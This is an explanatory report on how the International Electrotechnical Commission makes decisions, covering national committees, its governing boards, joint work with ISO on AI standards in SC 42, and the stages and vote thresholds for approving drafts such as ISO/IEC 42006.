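# How the International Electrotechnical Commission Makes Decisions: National Committees, the Standardization Management Board and Votes on AI Standards

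## National committees, the General Assembly and the IEC Board

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is a private, non-profit association in Geneva that publishes technical standards for electrical and electronic equipment and related technologies, including artificial intelligence. Committees of volunteer experts, rather than IEC staff, write the standards, and member countries vote on the drafts, each through a single national committee. A country's influence over an AI standard therefore depends on its type of membership, which committees it has joined and whom it sends to them.

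Here, a standard is a document that a recognised body has approved by consensus and that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Standards cover subjects as different as the dimensions of a plug and how an organisation should manage itself, as ISO/IEC 42001 does for organisations that develop, supply or use AI. The prefix "ISO/IEC" means that the IEC published the standard jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers most fields outside electrotechnology. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or a customer requires them, though many organisations follow them anyway.

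### Legal form and membership

In 1904, delegates to the International Electrical Congress in St. Louis called for a commission to standardise the names and ratings of electrical machinery. The IEC was founded in London in 1906 and moved to Geneva in 1948. In its audited accounts for 2025, the IEC (2026) describes itself as a non-profit corporate association under Articles 60 and following of the Swiss Civil Code, which also govern ordinary Swiss clubs. It has no founding treaty and states are not its members, unlike the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that also writes technical standards. Switzerland still grants the IEC some of the privileges of an international organisation. Under an agreement with the Swiss government in effect since 2009, it pays no federal, cantonal or communal taxes.

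IEC (2026), in its performance report for 2025, counted 89 member countries and 78 affiliates, for a total of 167. Members are either full or associate. The report does not give the number of each, but if all associates pay the same fee, there are probably 62 full members and 27 associates. This estimate is based on the accounts, which show that associates paid 629,100 Swiss francs in dues in 2024 and 648,000 in 2025. Those totals equal 27 fees of 23,300 francs and 27 fees of 24,000 francs, and in both years a single fee was about 0.2% of all national dues.

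According to the trade directory Agriculture XPRT's entry *International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC)*, full members can send experts to any committee, apply for management positions and vote in the General Assembly, the IEC's highest body. Associate members can read all the working documents but can send experts to only a limited number of committees, and they cannot hold management positions or vote in the Assembly. A trade directory is a weak source for constitutional rules, but the IEC's own papers support the main point, since the IEC invited only its full members to approve the 2025 accounts.

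Affiliates are mostly developing countries. They are not IEC members and pay no dues. Through the programme they get training, a quota of free publications, the right to adopt IEC standards nationally and a place at the annual General Meeting, as IEC's *Participation and engagement* explains.

The table lists these classes alongside the dues the IEC recorded for its standards work in 2025. The IEC calls the members that pay the most "Group A".

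| Class | Countries | Dues in 2025 (CHF) | Share of dues | Vote in the General Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full members in Group A | 62 with the row below (estimate) | 5,883,600 | 49% | Yes |
| Other full members | see above | 5,465,971 | 46% | Yes |
| Associate members | 27 (estimate) | 648,000 | 5% | No |
| Affiliates | 78 | none | none | No |

When the IEC's governing body set the dues for 2022, it kept the minimum contribution for full membership at 0.5% of total dues, according to IEC's *List of Decisions taken by Council since the November 2020 Council meeting* (2021). That was about 56,400 francs. The threshold may have changed since then. New Statutes, the IEC's constitution, took effect on 1 January 2025, and in IEC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) the Secretary-General mentions a reform of the funding mechanisms but doesn't give the new terms.

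### What a National Committee is

Each member country has one National Committee, and to join, the country must show that its committee meets the requirements of the Statutes. The main requirement is that the committee undertake to represent all the electrotechnical interests in its country: manufacturers, users, public agencies, professional societies and testing laboratories. The IEC lets each country choose the form of its committee. According to doc.surf's *international electrotechnical commission*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, some committees are wholly public, some wholly private and some a mixture.

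The United States has a private National Committee, which is part of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a non-profit body. For each IEC committee in which the country takes part, there is a US technical advisory group made up of companies, agencies, laboratories and other interested organisations. The group collects comments on each draft and settles on a position, and the National Committee casts the country's vote accordingly. For AI, a committee of INCITS, the US forum for information technology standards, does this work. The American vote on an AI standard therefore depends on an earlier vote or negotiation among the organisations in that committee, most of which pay a fee to belong. The international count records only the country's yes, no or abstention, so it does not show whether a minority of those organisations disagreed.

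National Committees also have a commercial stake in what they vote on, because they sell the standards. According to the IEC's figures for 2025, they paid it 8.6 million francs in royalties on their own sales, and it paid them 11.8 million in royalties on sales through its other channels. That second sum nearly equals the 12.0 million the committees paid in dues. The IEC limits itself to "passive sales" to avoid competing with its members, and the first item on its list of risks is that standards could become free of charge. When students of AI policy pay to read the standards that regulators cite, as some complain they must, the voting members share the income.

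### The General Assembly

The General Assembly meets once a year, and each full member has one vote. It was called the Council until the winter of 2021–22, and older descriptions of the IEC still use that name. On 7 October 2021 the Council approved new Statutes together with transitional rules, and sent them to all National Committees for final approval by electronic vote. IEC's *Confirmed decisions taken by correspondence in 2022 to date* (2022), dated 25 February 2022, already uses the new names General Assembly for the Council and IEC Board for the former Council Board.

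The business of that last Council meeting was typical. The members elected a future President, Jo Cops, and re-elected a Vice-President. They filled seats on the Council Board, on the Standardization Management Board (SMB), which manages the technical committees, and on the board for conformity assessment, the IEC's testing and certification work. They approved the audited accounts, the next year's budget and the distribution of dues. They also accepted an invitation from the United Kingdom to host the 2024 General Meeting.

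None of those decisions concerned the text of a standard. The Assembly decides on people, money and the constitution, and leaves technical content to the committees and to ballots of the National Committees. Changing the Statutes takes an extra step. After the 2021 revision was approved at the meeting, the National Committees had to vote on it separately under Article 22 of the Statutes then in force.

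The President chairs both the Assembly and the Board and serves a single three-year term, preceded by a year as President Elect and followed by two years as Deputy President. National Committees nominate the President, the Vice-Presidents and the Treasurer, but the IEC describes all of them as independent once in office. National Committees do not nominate the Secretary-General, who runs the Secretariat, which had 157 staff at the end of 2025.

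### The IEC Board and Group A

The IEC Board runs the organisation between meetings of the General Assembly. In February 2022, for example, it approved the procedure for moving money in and out of reserves and agreed to the appointment of a Deputy Secretary-General. It also launched a fund for small environmental and social projects, with 1% of the IEC's capital and reserves a year for three years. At the same meeting it approved a proposed Strategic Plan, which then went to the General Assembly for approval. The SMB and the other boards report to the IEC Board on their operational plans.

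The Board also handles relations with ISO, which matters for AI because the two organisations share the committee that develops AI standards. In June 2022 ISO's Secretary-General asked the Board to agree to a joint task force on that committee, and it did. In 2025 a Board decision and a matching resolution of ISO's Council led to a joint unit to develop standards in digital, machine-usable form. The two Secretaries-General signed the agreement for the unit on 16 June that year, on the authority of the Board and the Council.

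Board members serve three-year terms, and some seats are reserved for the national committees that pay the most. In October 2021 the Council filled five seats in two separate decisions, electing Chenguang Guo of China as a "financial Group A" member in one and members from Italy, Singapore, Canada and Austria in the other. At the same meeting it filled SMB seats in a similar way, appointing a Chinese member "automatically" and electing an Austrian and a Canadian. All full members vote in these elections, so the largest payers do not simply install whomever they like. But they are guaranteed a seat, while countries such as Singapore and Austria have to compete for one.

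### Where the AI work happens

The IEC counted 229 committees in 2025, and most of its AI standards come from one that it shares with ISO. In 1987 ISO and the IEC merged their overlapping work on information technology into a joint committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1. In 2017 JTC 1 set up a subcommittee for artificial intelligence, SC 42. ANSI provides the secretariat, which runs the subcommittee's business. The standards SC 42 produced in 2025 included ones on the transparency of AI systems (ISO/IEC 12792), on assessing their impact (ISO/IEC 42005) and on the competence of the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC 42006), as well as the first part of a series on testing.

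Other committees besides SC 42 work on AI and related technology. SC 43, another subcommittee of JTC 1, covers brain-computer interfaces. The IEC's own committees deal with AI in the equipment they already cover, and the clearest case is medical equipment, which belongs to IEC Technical Committee 62. Who votes depends on which committee does the work. The IEC's National Committees vote in the IEC's own committees, while the voters in SC 42 are "National Bodies", the joint rulebook's term for members of ISO or the IEC.

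A country can join a committee as a participating member (P-member) or an observing member (O-member). P-members must vote on the committee's ballots and contribute to its work. O-members receive the documents and may comment, but have no such duty. Each country chooses separately for each committee, so it may be a P-member on power cables and absent on AI. O-members can still vote on the main draft of an International Standard, which goes to all National Bodies.

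Each country has one delegation and one vote in a joint committee. Different bodies often represent a country in ISO and in the IEC, and they must agree on who speaks for it. Germany, for example, has DIN in ISO and DKE, the German electrotechnical commission, in the IEC. The joint arrangement also benefits poorer countries, because a country that is only an affiliate of the IEC can take part in SC 42 if it is a full member of ISO. The IEC's membership classes therefore exclude fewer countries from work on AI standards than from work on, say, wind turbine standards.

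### Does one country, one vote make members equal?

The IEC wrote in its performance report that each member, "no matter how big or small", has a single vote. This overstates voting rights in the General Assembly, where associate members have no vote. If the estimate above is right, 62 of the 167 countries that the IEC counts can vote on its leadership and budget.

Among those 62, however, the claim is true. Each Group A member has the same vote in the Assembly as the smallest full member, although Group A pays 49% of the dues. If votes were proportional to dues, Group A would be just short of a majority. It also could not easily get its way by withholding its dues, since dues of all kinds supplied only 37% of operating income in 2025, less than sales and royalties did. Group A's seats on the Board do give it a real but limited advantage.

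The more serious doubt concerns the years before any ballot. The average IEC standard published in 2025 had taken 32.9 months to develop. For most of that time a small group of experts drafts the text, and under the joint rules they act in a personal capacity, not as delegates with a national vote. In a newsletter of the US National Committee, ANSI explains why American companies should want to take part at this stage. Subgroups work out the technical content of proposals before national voting. They also review the comments that countries submit with their votes, which lets experts defend their positions "and influence the final outcome". ANSI also recommends leadership roles such as convenor, the person who chairs a drafting group. ANSI is recruiting participants here and may overstate their influence, but it knows the process well, and it advises firms that want influence to send an engineer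 early.

The IEC does not pay the engineers who prepare its standards. Their employers do, which is the basis of the complaint that industry dominates. The figure usually given is that about 90% of those who prepare IEC standards work in industry. It appears in doc.surf's encyclopedia text next to a membership map from 2012, with no explanation of who counted or how. It is not a reliable guide to AI, where universities and public agencies may well be more active than they are in switchgear. The IEC's own figures do not settle the matter. Its annual report gives 23,333 experts, while its performance report for the same year gives 30,000. The performance report breaks down the Secretariat's 157 employees by sex, age and seniority, but gives only a total for the experts. A count of SC 42's experts, convenors and project leaders by country and employer would test the complaint better than any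 argument about voting rules.

Industry's defenders reply that a standard is useless if manufacturers cannot apply it, and that the people who know whether they can mostly work for manufacturers. This argument is persuasive for cable insulation but less so for the social impact of AI systems, where the people affected are not the people who build the product, and technical training gives no special authority over what counts as harm. Consumer groups and other civil society organisations are not members of the IEC, so they must persuade their National Committee or find a liaison organisation, which can contribute to a committee but not vote. The IEC, ISO and ITU committed themselves to "inclusive" AI standards in the Seoul Statement of December 2025, announced at a summit with over 300 participants from 65 countries, but attending a summit takes much less time and money than spending three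 years in a working group.

Participation by poorer countries is slowly declining. The IEC had 86 affiliates in 2022 and 78 in 2025, while the number of members rose by one, so promotion to membership explains little of the fall. More than 40 affiliate delegates attended the 2025 General Meeting, and ten countries took part in a mentoring programme that pairs an affiliate with an established member. Affiliates mainly learn how to use standards. The IEC reports that when Brazil mentored Cabo Verde, the work covered awareness and engagement, the use of IEC standards in Cabo Verde's regulations, and the testing and certification of imports. This is useful to a small importing country, probably more useful than a place in a drafting group, but it does not give Cabo Verde a role in writing the rules it adopts.

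The opposite objection to equal votes is that they favour regions with many small states. Each European country has its own vote, so Europe has many votes to the United States' one. European committees already work together in CENELEC, the regional body for electrotechnical standards, and can compare positions before an international ballot. Finding out whether they vote as a bloc on AI would require the ballot records of SC 42. Their interests on AI are not identical, and a common regional standard does not oblige a country to vote for the same text internationally.

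Most alternatives to equal voting would weaken small countries, because weighting votes by dues, market size or number of experts would shift power to the countries that already supply the drafts. Under the present rule, a small full member can join any committee, nominate candidates for the Board, and cast a vote against a draft that counts as much as China's. It can also object during drafting, and consensus in the IEC requires the others to deal with sustained opposition on matters of substance from an important part of those concerned. These are mostly powers to stop or amend, and a small country will find it hard to do more without an expert in the working group.

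## The Standardization Management Board

The IEC Board delegates the management of standards work to the Standardization Management Board (SMB). The SMB has 15 voting seats for 89 member countries, so the rule of one vote per country does not apply there. It decides which committees exist, what they may work on and which countries run them. It does not vote on the text of standards, but its decisions affect who drafts them and which countries must vote.

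### Members and voting

The General Assembly elects the 15 members, and their National Committees name alternates, according to *International Electrotechnical Commission*, an explanatory article from Journals of India. The chair and the Treasurer, who sits on the board ex officio, have no vote. For some seats, though, the election is a formality. China's member, for example, took a seat "automatically" in 2021. Automatic seats probably depend on a country's weight in the IEC, as Group A's seats on the IEC Board do. Dues are the obvious measure of that weight, though the number of committee secretariats a country runs may also count.

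IEC's *Decisions and report from SMB meeting 176* (2023) and *Decisions and report from SMB meeting 180* (2024) name members or alternates from 13 countries: Australia, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Spain, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of these countries is in Africa or South America. Later elections may have changed some of the membership, but Germany still had a member in 2026, Florian Spiteller of DKE, according to IEC's *Focus Topics Collection*. ISO's counterpart, the Technical Management Board (TMB), also has 15 members but draws them more widely. Ohde (2026) lists Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia among them in *第96回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告*, a report for Japan's economy ministry on the TMB's June meeting.

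Vimal Mahendru of India, an IEC Vice-President, has chaired the SMB since January 2023, according to CEI Magazine's *We want the IEC to be a driving force for emerging tech*. The Canara Post's *India wins the International Electrotechnical Commission Vice Presidency* (2022) reported that India won over 90% of the full members' votes for the 2023–25 term, so members may since have re-elected or replaced him.

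The SMB meets three times a year. It settles routine business by consent, as when it approved 21 committee reports together in June 2024. For contested decisions, its decision lists record the outcome but not the vote count or the names of those opposed. A company or consumer group that wants to know how its country's member voted has to ask its National Committee.

If the IEC has about 62 full members, at least 47 of them have no vote on the SMB at any given time. Defenders of a small board usually argue that somebody has to settle disputes between committees, and that an assembly that meets once a year cannot. That argument is reasonable for a dispute over air cleaners, but less convincing when the board overrules a committee in which every participating country had a vote, as it did over smart cities.

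### What the board controls

Clause 1.1 of the Directives, the joint rulebook in force since 5 October 2026, sets out the powers of both technical management boards (ISO/IEC, 2026). The table shows how the main powers work in the IEC's own committees.

| Decision | Who else decides | Role of the SMB |
|---|---|---|
| New technical committee | All National Committees: two-thirds of those voting in favour, and five supporters willing to take part | Establishes it, or gives the work to an existing committee |
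| New subcommittee | Two-thirds of the parent committee's P-members voting | Ratifies or refuses |
| Chair of a technical committee | The committee's secretariat nominates | Approves, for up to six years at first |
| Chair of a subcommittee | The subcommittee's secretariat nominates; two-thirds of the parent's P-members voting approve | None |
| Secretariat of a technical committee | Countries volunteer | Allocates |
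| Secretariat of a subcommittee | The parent committee | Decides if two or more countries volunteer |
| Text of a standard | National Bodies vote on the drafts | Hears appeals, on narrow grounds |

The board also approves the titles, scopes and work programmes of technical committees, and it can influence a proposal for a new committee before any country votes. The Secretariat reviews each proposal and may return it for changes. If the proposer refuses to make them, the SMB decides whether the ballot goes ahead. In June 2024 China proposed a technical committee on sensing technologies for power systems. The SMB found significant overlaps with at least five existing committees and advised China to talk to them first. For an American proposal on electronic labelling, the board asked for a webinar with the affected committees, after which the Secretariat would submit a final version to the National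 Committees.

The board spends much of its time on disputes over who should standardise what. Under a 1976 agreement, the IEC covers electrical and electronic engineering, ISO covers everything else, and the two settle unclear cases together. Committees first try to resolve an overlap through liaison, then staff and experts from both organisations meet, and the boards decide only after that. At its June 2024 meeting, the SMB proposed that an IEC subcommittee and an ISO subcommittee that were both standardising air cleaners hold a joint meeting to divide the projects between them.

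These decisions can affect what a standard says, even though they are not votes on its content. Moving a project to another committee changes which experts draft it and which countries must vote on it as P-members. The SMB can also make a guide compulsory. In 2024 it decided that all IEC committees must apply its guide on environmental aspects of products by January 2026. It could in principle do the same with a guide on AI.

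Within an agreed scope, however, the committee mostly chooses its own projects. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an issue of the US National Committee's newsletter, USNC Current, reports that SC 42 had not yet started a separate project on AI agents and was extending its existing standards instead. Anyone who wants such a project would do better to lobby SC 42's members than the SMB.

### Appeals

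A P-member of SC 42 that believes the subcommittee has broken the Directives has eight weeks to send a documented appeal to the secretariat of JTC 1, the parent committee. JTC 1's P-members then consider the case. If they support SC 42, the member can appeal to the technical management board. The Secretary-General must refer the appeal to the board within four weeks, and the board considers it at its next meeting, where both sides can argue their case remotely. The last appeal in the IEC is to the IEC Board, which has 12 weeks to make a final decision.

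A country that took the full time allowed at each stage could wait more than a year for that decision, because the SMB meets only three times a year. Work on the draft continues in the meantime, up to and including the final approval ballot. An appeal is therefore a poor way to stop a text that most countries support.

A P-member can appeal only on the grounds that a committee broke the rules or acted against the interests of international trade or of public concerns such as safety, health or the environment. An appeal against a decision on a proposal or draft must also raise a question of principle or concern a draft that could damage the reputation of ISO or the IEC. A country that lost a vote on the definition of an AI system could not appeal solely on the grounds that the definition is bad.

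A case from ISO shows how a board applies the test. In early 2026 the Australian and Canadian standards bodies appealed against a new project on managing risks and opportunities, arguing that it duplicated ISO 31000, the risk management standard. According to Ohde, the TMB saw its job as judging whether the appeals had sufficient grounds, not whether the proposal was right. It let the project continue in line with the ballot, but told the drafting group to deal with the comments on overlap and report back.

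The appeals clause refers to "the technical management board" in the singular and has no separate procedure for joint committees. This matters for AI because JTC 1 has two such boards above it, and the clause contains no rule for which should prevail if they disagreed about an appeal from SC 42.

### Why JTC 1 answers to two boards

JTC 1 belongs to ISO and the IEC jointly, so neither can reorganise it alone. Under the Directives, a joint technical committee can be established only by a common decision of the SMB and the TMB. One of the two organisations handles the administration, but this does not give its board final authority.

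The choice of JTC 1's next chair followed this pattern. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) named Laura Lindsay at its November plenary, subject to approval by both boards. The Japanese Standards Association's bilingual collection of TMB resolutions, *2026年 TMB 決議* (JSA, 2026), dates that board's approval to 7 January 2026. Lindsay takes over in 2027.

The boards can also send topics to JTC 1. In March 2026 the TMB asked it to look at resource-efficient software and report by October. JTC 1 assigned the subject to its subcommittee SC 39, which planned a Technical Report with help from SC 42 experts (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

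For a country that wants to change something in JTC 1, joint supervision mainly means having to persuade two groups of 15 with different members and institutional interests. It prevents either organisation from taking over information technology standards, and it makes changes easier to refuse than to approve.

### Smart cities, June 2024

When JTC 1 proposed for the second time to set up a subcommittee on information technology for smart cities, three bodies were already working on the subject: a JTC 1 working group, an ISO technical committee on sustainable cities and an IEC systems committee, which coordinates work across several fields.

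On 14 June 2024, the SMB rejected the subcommittee. It said that smart cities needed a coherent approach and better use of the available experts. The TMB agreed, and the two boards set up a joint group, with four members from each, to design a broader structure and plan how to move the existing work into it. The SMB's four members came from China, Mexico, the UK and the US. No committee was to change until the group reported.

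The SMB's reasoning was sound, because a subcommittee under JTC 1 would have strengthened one of the three competitors and left the overlap in place. The broader structure was also created. By January 2026 the boards listed smart cities among three joint technical committees they had recently approved, which gave the subject a committee of the same rank as JTC 1 and outside its control. The transition was slow, and JTC 1's working group on smart cities was still active in November 2025.

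The refusal weakened the principle of equal votes. Under the present rules, JTC 1 needs two-thirds of its voting P-members to create a subcommittee. If a similar majority supported the proposal in 2024, two small boards overruled most of the countries doing the work. Such refusals seem uncommon. Between January and June 2026, the TMB ratified seven new subcommittees and refused one, on components for refrigeration.

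SC 42 itself needed the consent of the two boards when JTC 1 created it in 2017, and they gave it. The most likely explanation for the different result is that AI had no established rival committees with a claim to the whole subject. Nor did a subcommittee on quantum computing have such rivals when the TMB ratified it in April 2026, under a joint committee already devoted to quantum technologies.

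The boards sometimes approve a new committee even when its work overlaps with that of existing ones. On 16 January 2026 the SMB and the TMB approved a joint committee on digital product passports, which are electronic records of a product's composition and history. Several committees already had related work under way, so the boards attached conditions, which JSA reproduces. The new committee had to coordinate with the existing ones and report on this in June. An ISO project already at the ballot stage would move to the new committee if approved. The IEC would keep the electrotechnical aspects of every application. Germany's DIN received the secretariat. The SMB also revoked one of its decisions from the previous year to make way for the agreement, which suggests that the two boards started from different positions.

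### Decisions on AI

Most of the SMB's recent decisions on AI concern how committees may use AI tools, not what standards should require of AI systems, although titles such as "Governance of Artificial Intelligence" can suggest otherwise. An interview published by DKE distinguishes developing standards and tests for AI from deciding how people should use AI in their own work.

The SMB has addressed the substance of AI mainly through SEG 10, an evaluation group on ethics in AI applications. The Directives define such a group as an open body that examines whether new standards are needed. It normally lasts 18 to 24 months and can admit experts from outside ISO and the IEC. It cannot write a standard or take a vote, and its report must include minority views. These rules make it one of the easier ways for an ethicist or a civil society group to take part, but its recommendations are not binding.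 They lead to a standard only if a committee takes them up and countries supply the experts.

The work on AI tools began with an SMB group, ahG 96. In June 2024 the board welcomed the group's draft guide to using AI in committee work, asked for a first published version by October and told the Secretariat to discuss a common version with ISO. At the same meeting it set up a joint task force with the TMB to maintain the guide, collect feedback from committees and coordinate trials of AI tools. An Australian convened the IEC side, which had members from Canada, Italy, Mexico, the UK and the US.

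In February 2026 the SMB removed the trials from the task force's remit. The TMB agreed in March. Ohde (2026) explains in *第95回 ISO/TMB（技術管理評議会）結果報告* that the aim was to streamline similar activities elsewhere in the two organisations. On 22 June the boards met in Madrid, concluded that the task force had finished its work and disbanded it. By then both organisations had put the updated guidance on their websites. The boards also made AI in standardization a standing item for their joint meetings.

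The Directives themselves now include one rule on AI tools, which does not affect the content of SC 42's AI standards. Committees may use authorised AI tools to prepare minutes, under the same conditions as recordings. The secretary must keep recordings and transcripts confidential, may not share them with third parties and must destroy them once the committee has approved the minutes. This seems to rule out pasting a transcript into a public chatbot.

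The reviews of the joint committees could matter more for AI standards than any of this. By June 2024 an ISO and IEC task force that included SMB representatives was conducting a strategic review of JTC 1, and the review's second phase was on the TMB's agenda in March 2026. In January 2026 the SMB and the TMB also revived a separate task force on joint committees in general. Its mandate covers how existing joint committees work, the criteria for creating new ones and the boards' procedure for deciding on them. Its report is due by the end of 2026. New criteria could make it easier or harder to move a growing part of SC 42's work into a committee of its own.

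DKE, the host of the IEC's General Meeting in Hamburg in November 2026, listed among the topics whether the IEC could revise the consensus principle and set different rules for majority decisions. A discussion there could not by itself change how countries vote on AI standards, because both the SMB and the TMB must approve any amendment to the Directives.

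## How a draft is proposed, revised and voted on

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, countries vote at least twice on a new International Standard, first on whether to start the project and later on a complete draft. In between, a group of experts writes the text, and the committee's members comment on it until the chair judges that they broadly agree. If the committee makes technical changes after the second vote, a third vote on a final draft usually follows.

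The table shows each stage under the rules in force since 5 October 2026. A Technical Specification, a term used in the last column, is a document that a committee can publish when it cannot yet agree on an International Standard.

| Stage and document | Who acts | Time allowed | What approval needs | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary: preliminary work item (PWI), optional | The committee adopts it and assigns it to a group | 24 months | Simple majority of P-members voting | Automatic cancellation |
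| Proposal: new work item proposal (NP) | P-members vote | 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair so decides | Two-thirds of P-members voting, plus experts from four or five of them | No project; if only experts are lacking, a four-week ballot can seek more |
| Preparatory: working draft (WD) | A working group writes | No separate limit | Consensus in the group | The group keeps drafting |
| Committee: committee draft (CD) | P-members and O-members comment | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft | Consensus among P-members, in the chair's judgement | A new CD, a Technical Specification, postponement or abandonment |
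| Enquiry: DIS or CDV | All National Bodies vote | 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-member votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | A revised enquiry draft (8-week vote), a new CD, a draft Technical Specification or cancellation |
| Approval: final draft International Standard (FDIS) | All National Bodies vote | 6 weeks | Same as for the enquiry draft | The committee resubmits a modified draft, publishes a Technical Specification or cancels |
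| Publication | Staff in Geneva correct errors and publish | 6 weeks | No further vote | Not applicable |

ISO calls the enquiry draft a draft International Standard (DIS), and the IEC calls it a committee draft for vote (CDV). ISO administers SC 42, according to the *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024). SC 42's enquiry drafts are therefore DISs, while a draft on AI in medical equipment from the IEC's Technical Committee 62 would be a CDV. The voting period and thresholds are the same for both.

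### Starting a project

A committee that is unsure about an idea can first study it as a preliminary work item. This work can produce an outline or a first draft, but it does not have to lead to a project. In 2024, for example, SC 42's plans included a preliminary item on guidelines for auditing AI management systems.

Countries, the committee's secretariat, other committees, the technical management board, the Secretary-General and some liaison organisations can submit an NP, but companies cannot. The proposer must nominate a project leader, supply a draft or at least an outline, and explain how the work fits the committee's business plan.

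To start the project, two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve the NP. Abstentions and negative votes without a written justification do not count, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge the quality of a justification. At least four of the P-members that voted in favour must also nominate experts if the committee has 16 or fewer P-members, and at least five must do so if it has more. SC 42 had at least 40 P-members in 2024, so its projects need experts from at least five.

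Five is a low minimum for a committee of that size. If 30 P-members vote, 20 approve and five of those offer experts, the project starts, even though the other 15 supporters may never help write it. A committee can set a higher minimum. If a proposal wins the vote but attracts too few experts, the proposer has two weeks to ask for a four-week ballot to find more.

### Drafting and consensus

The project leader and the experts then write the working draft. If they agree that the scope needs to expand, two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve the change. When the draft is ready, the secretariat circulates it to the whole committee as a committee draft (CD). This stage is the main opportunity for countries to change the content.

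Within four weeks after the deadline for comments, the secretariat compiles them and proposes discussing the draft at a meeting, circulating a revised CD or moving to the enquiry stage. If two or more P-members object within eight weeks to a proposal to circulate a revised CD or move to enquiry, the committee must hold a meeting. It must respond to every comment but need not accept any.

The chair decides whether there is consensus on a CD, and countries do not vote on it. The Directives define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the concerned interests. Those involved must also try to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. If the chair doubts that there is consensus on a revised CD, a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting can be enough to move it forward.

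Opposition counts as "sustained" only if the opponents express it at minuted meetings and maintain it, and if they make up an important part of the concerned interests. The committee's leadership decides case by case who those interests are. The leadership records opposition that does not qualify and carries on. It must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition but does not have to succeed, because such opposition is "not akin to a right to veto".

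Suppose three countries and a consumer organisation insist at every meeting that a draft on bias in AI systems needs a minimum test, and everyone else refuses. The rules allow the chair either to look for a compromise or to decide that the four are too small a part of those concerned and move on. The three countries could then appeal, on limited grounds, or vote against the enquiry draft, but the consumer organisation has no vote. At the enquiry stage, the concept of sustained opposition no longer applies and only the number of votes matters.

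The chair can also skip the CD stage, in cooperation with the secretariat and the project leader or the head of the working group. According to a circular about the new rules (ISO, 2026), this no longer requires a committee decision. This is a considerable power for someone who has no vote, although the Directives advise against skipping the stage if that could compromise consensus or quality.

### Counting the votes

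For an enquiry draft to pass, at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast, by P-members and other countries together, may be against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are excluded from both counts, although abstaining does satisfy a P-member's duty to vote.

In the invented ballot below, P-members vote 20 for and 6 against, and other countries vote 4 for and 6 against. The right-hand column shows the result if four of the other countries' negative votes came without technical comments.

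| | All votes valid | Four negative votes invalid |
|---|---|---|
| P-member votes in favour (at least two-thirds) | 20 of 26 (77%) | 20 of 26 (77%) |
| All votes against (no more than a quarter) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

Four countries would thus have lost the ballot by leaving the comment form blank. The rule is reasonable, since a committee cannot fix a problem that nobody has described. But it is harder on small standards bodies with no AI specialist to write the comments than on large ones with dozens.

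The test that covers all votes lets countries outside the committee block a draft. If all 26 P-members in the example voted in favour, nine negative votes from other countries would still defeat it (9 of 35, or 26%). The P-member test prevents those countries from passing a draft that lacks enough support within the committee. If the P-members split 16 to 10, the draft fails with 62% in favour, no matter how many other countries support it.

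Whether a comment is "technical" could matter more for AI than for most subjects, because many objections to AI standards concern fairness or rights. If the comments submitted with a negative vote are not clearly technical, the committee manager must contact the country within two weeks of the ballot closing. If the two cannot agree, the question goes to the technical management board. A country with an ethical objection would be wise to write it as a change to a particular clause.

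A country may not make a vote in favour conditional on changes. If it wants changes but can accept the draft without them, it can vote yes and send comments. If it cannot accept the draft as it stands, it has to vote no. After the vote, the working group reviews the comments and the chair decides on the next step. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If it passes but needs technical changes, the chair can register the revised text as a final draft International Standard (FDIS) or put it to one more enquiry vote, lasting eight weeks.

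The FDIS has to pass the same two tests, but countries can no longer negotiate over the text. The committee keeps their comments for the next review of the standard, and only obvious editorial errors can still be corrected. If the FDIS fails, it goes back to the committee.

### ISO/IEC 42006 from draft to publication

ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, followed the earlier rules. The AI Standards Hub, a British website, dates its pre-draft stage to 27 January 2023 and its draft to 25 October 2023. The October date fits the enquiry draft, which ISO/IEC (2023) issued that month.

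By 17 October 2024, the committee had issued its report on the enquiry vote, and ISO/IEC DIS 42006 had been approved for registration as an FDIS. The cover of the final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) lists a voting period of 19 February to 16 April 2025, which is eight weeks, compared with six under the present rules. The standard was published on 7 July, about four months after the due date of 28 February listed in its catalogue entry (ISO/IEC, 2025). The public entries do not give the vote counts for either ballot.

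The text changed between the two ballots. The scope of the enquiry draft covered organisations that "develop or use AI systems or both", and the final draft added those that provide them. The enquiry draft also stated that any body certifying AI management systems "shall" demonstrate the requirements. The final draft stated only that the requirements, when implemented, support the demonstration of competence. The softer wording may simply reflect the drafting rule that a scope clause should not contain requirements, rather than a decision to relax the obligation.

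Even after the final vote, a heading in ISO/IEC 42006 about "external technical experts" was changed to include external auditors. The new heading matches the one in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard on which ISO/IEC 42006 builds, so the change was probably an editorial correction.

The project took a little over 29 months from the first of these dates to publication. If the enquiry vote lasted 12 weeks, as it would now, the two ballots took about 20 weeks in total. The longest gap was the year between the enquiry draft and its clearance for the final vote. Dealing with comments probably took most of that year.

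### What changed on 5 October 2026

Until October 2026, SC 42 worked under its own version of the rules, ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2024* (2024). ISO's committees and the IEC's each had a separate consolidated edition. The 2026 Directives replaced all three, giving ISO and the IEC a single set of procedures for the first time. The only change ISO listed to the thresholds for approving a draft is a clarification of which votes count.

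The biggest change for most projects is the time limit. A project is cancelled automatically if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, or the enquiry stage six months before that deadline. An International Standard can get a single extension of up to 12 months. The previous limit was five years, with a nine-month extension, according to *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント*, a presentation for the Japanese Standards Association (濱岡, 2026). The new limit also applies to projects already under way, and those that already had an extension now have 48 months in total.

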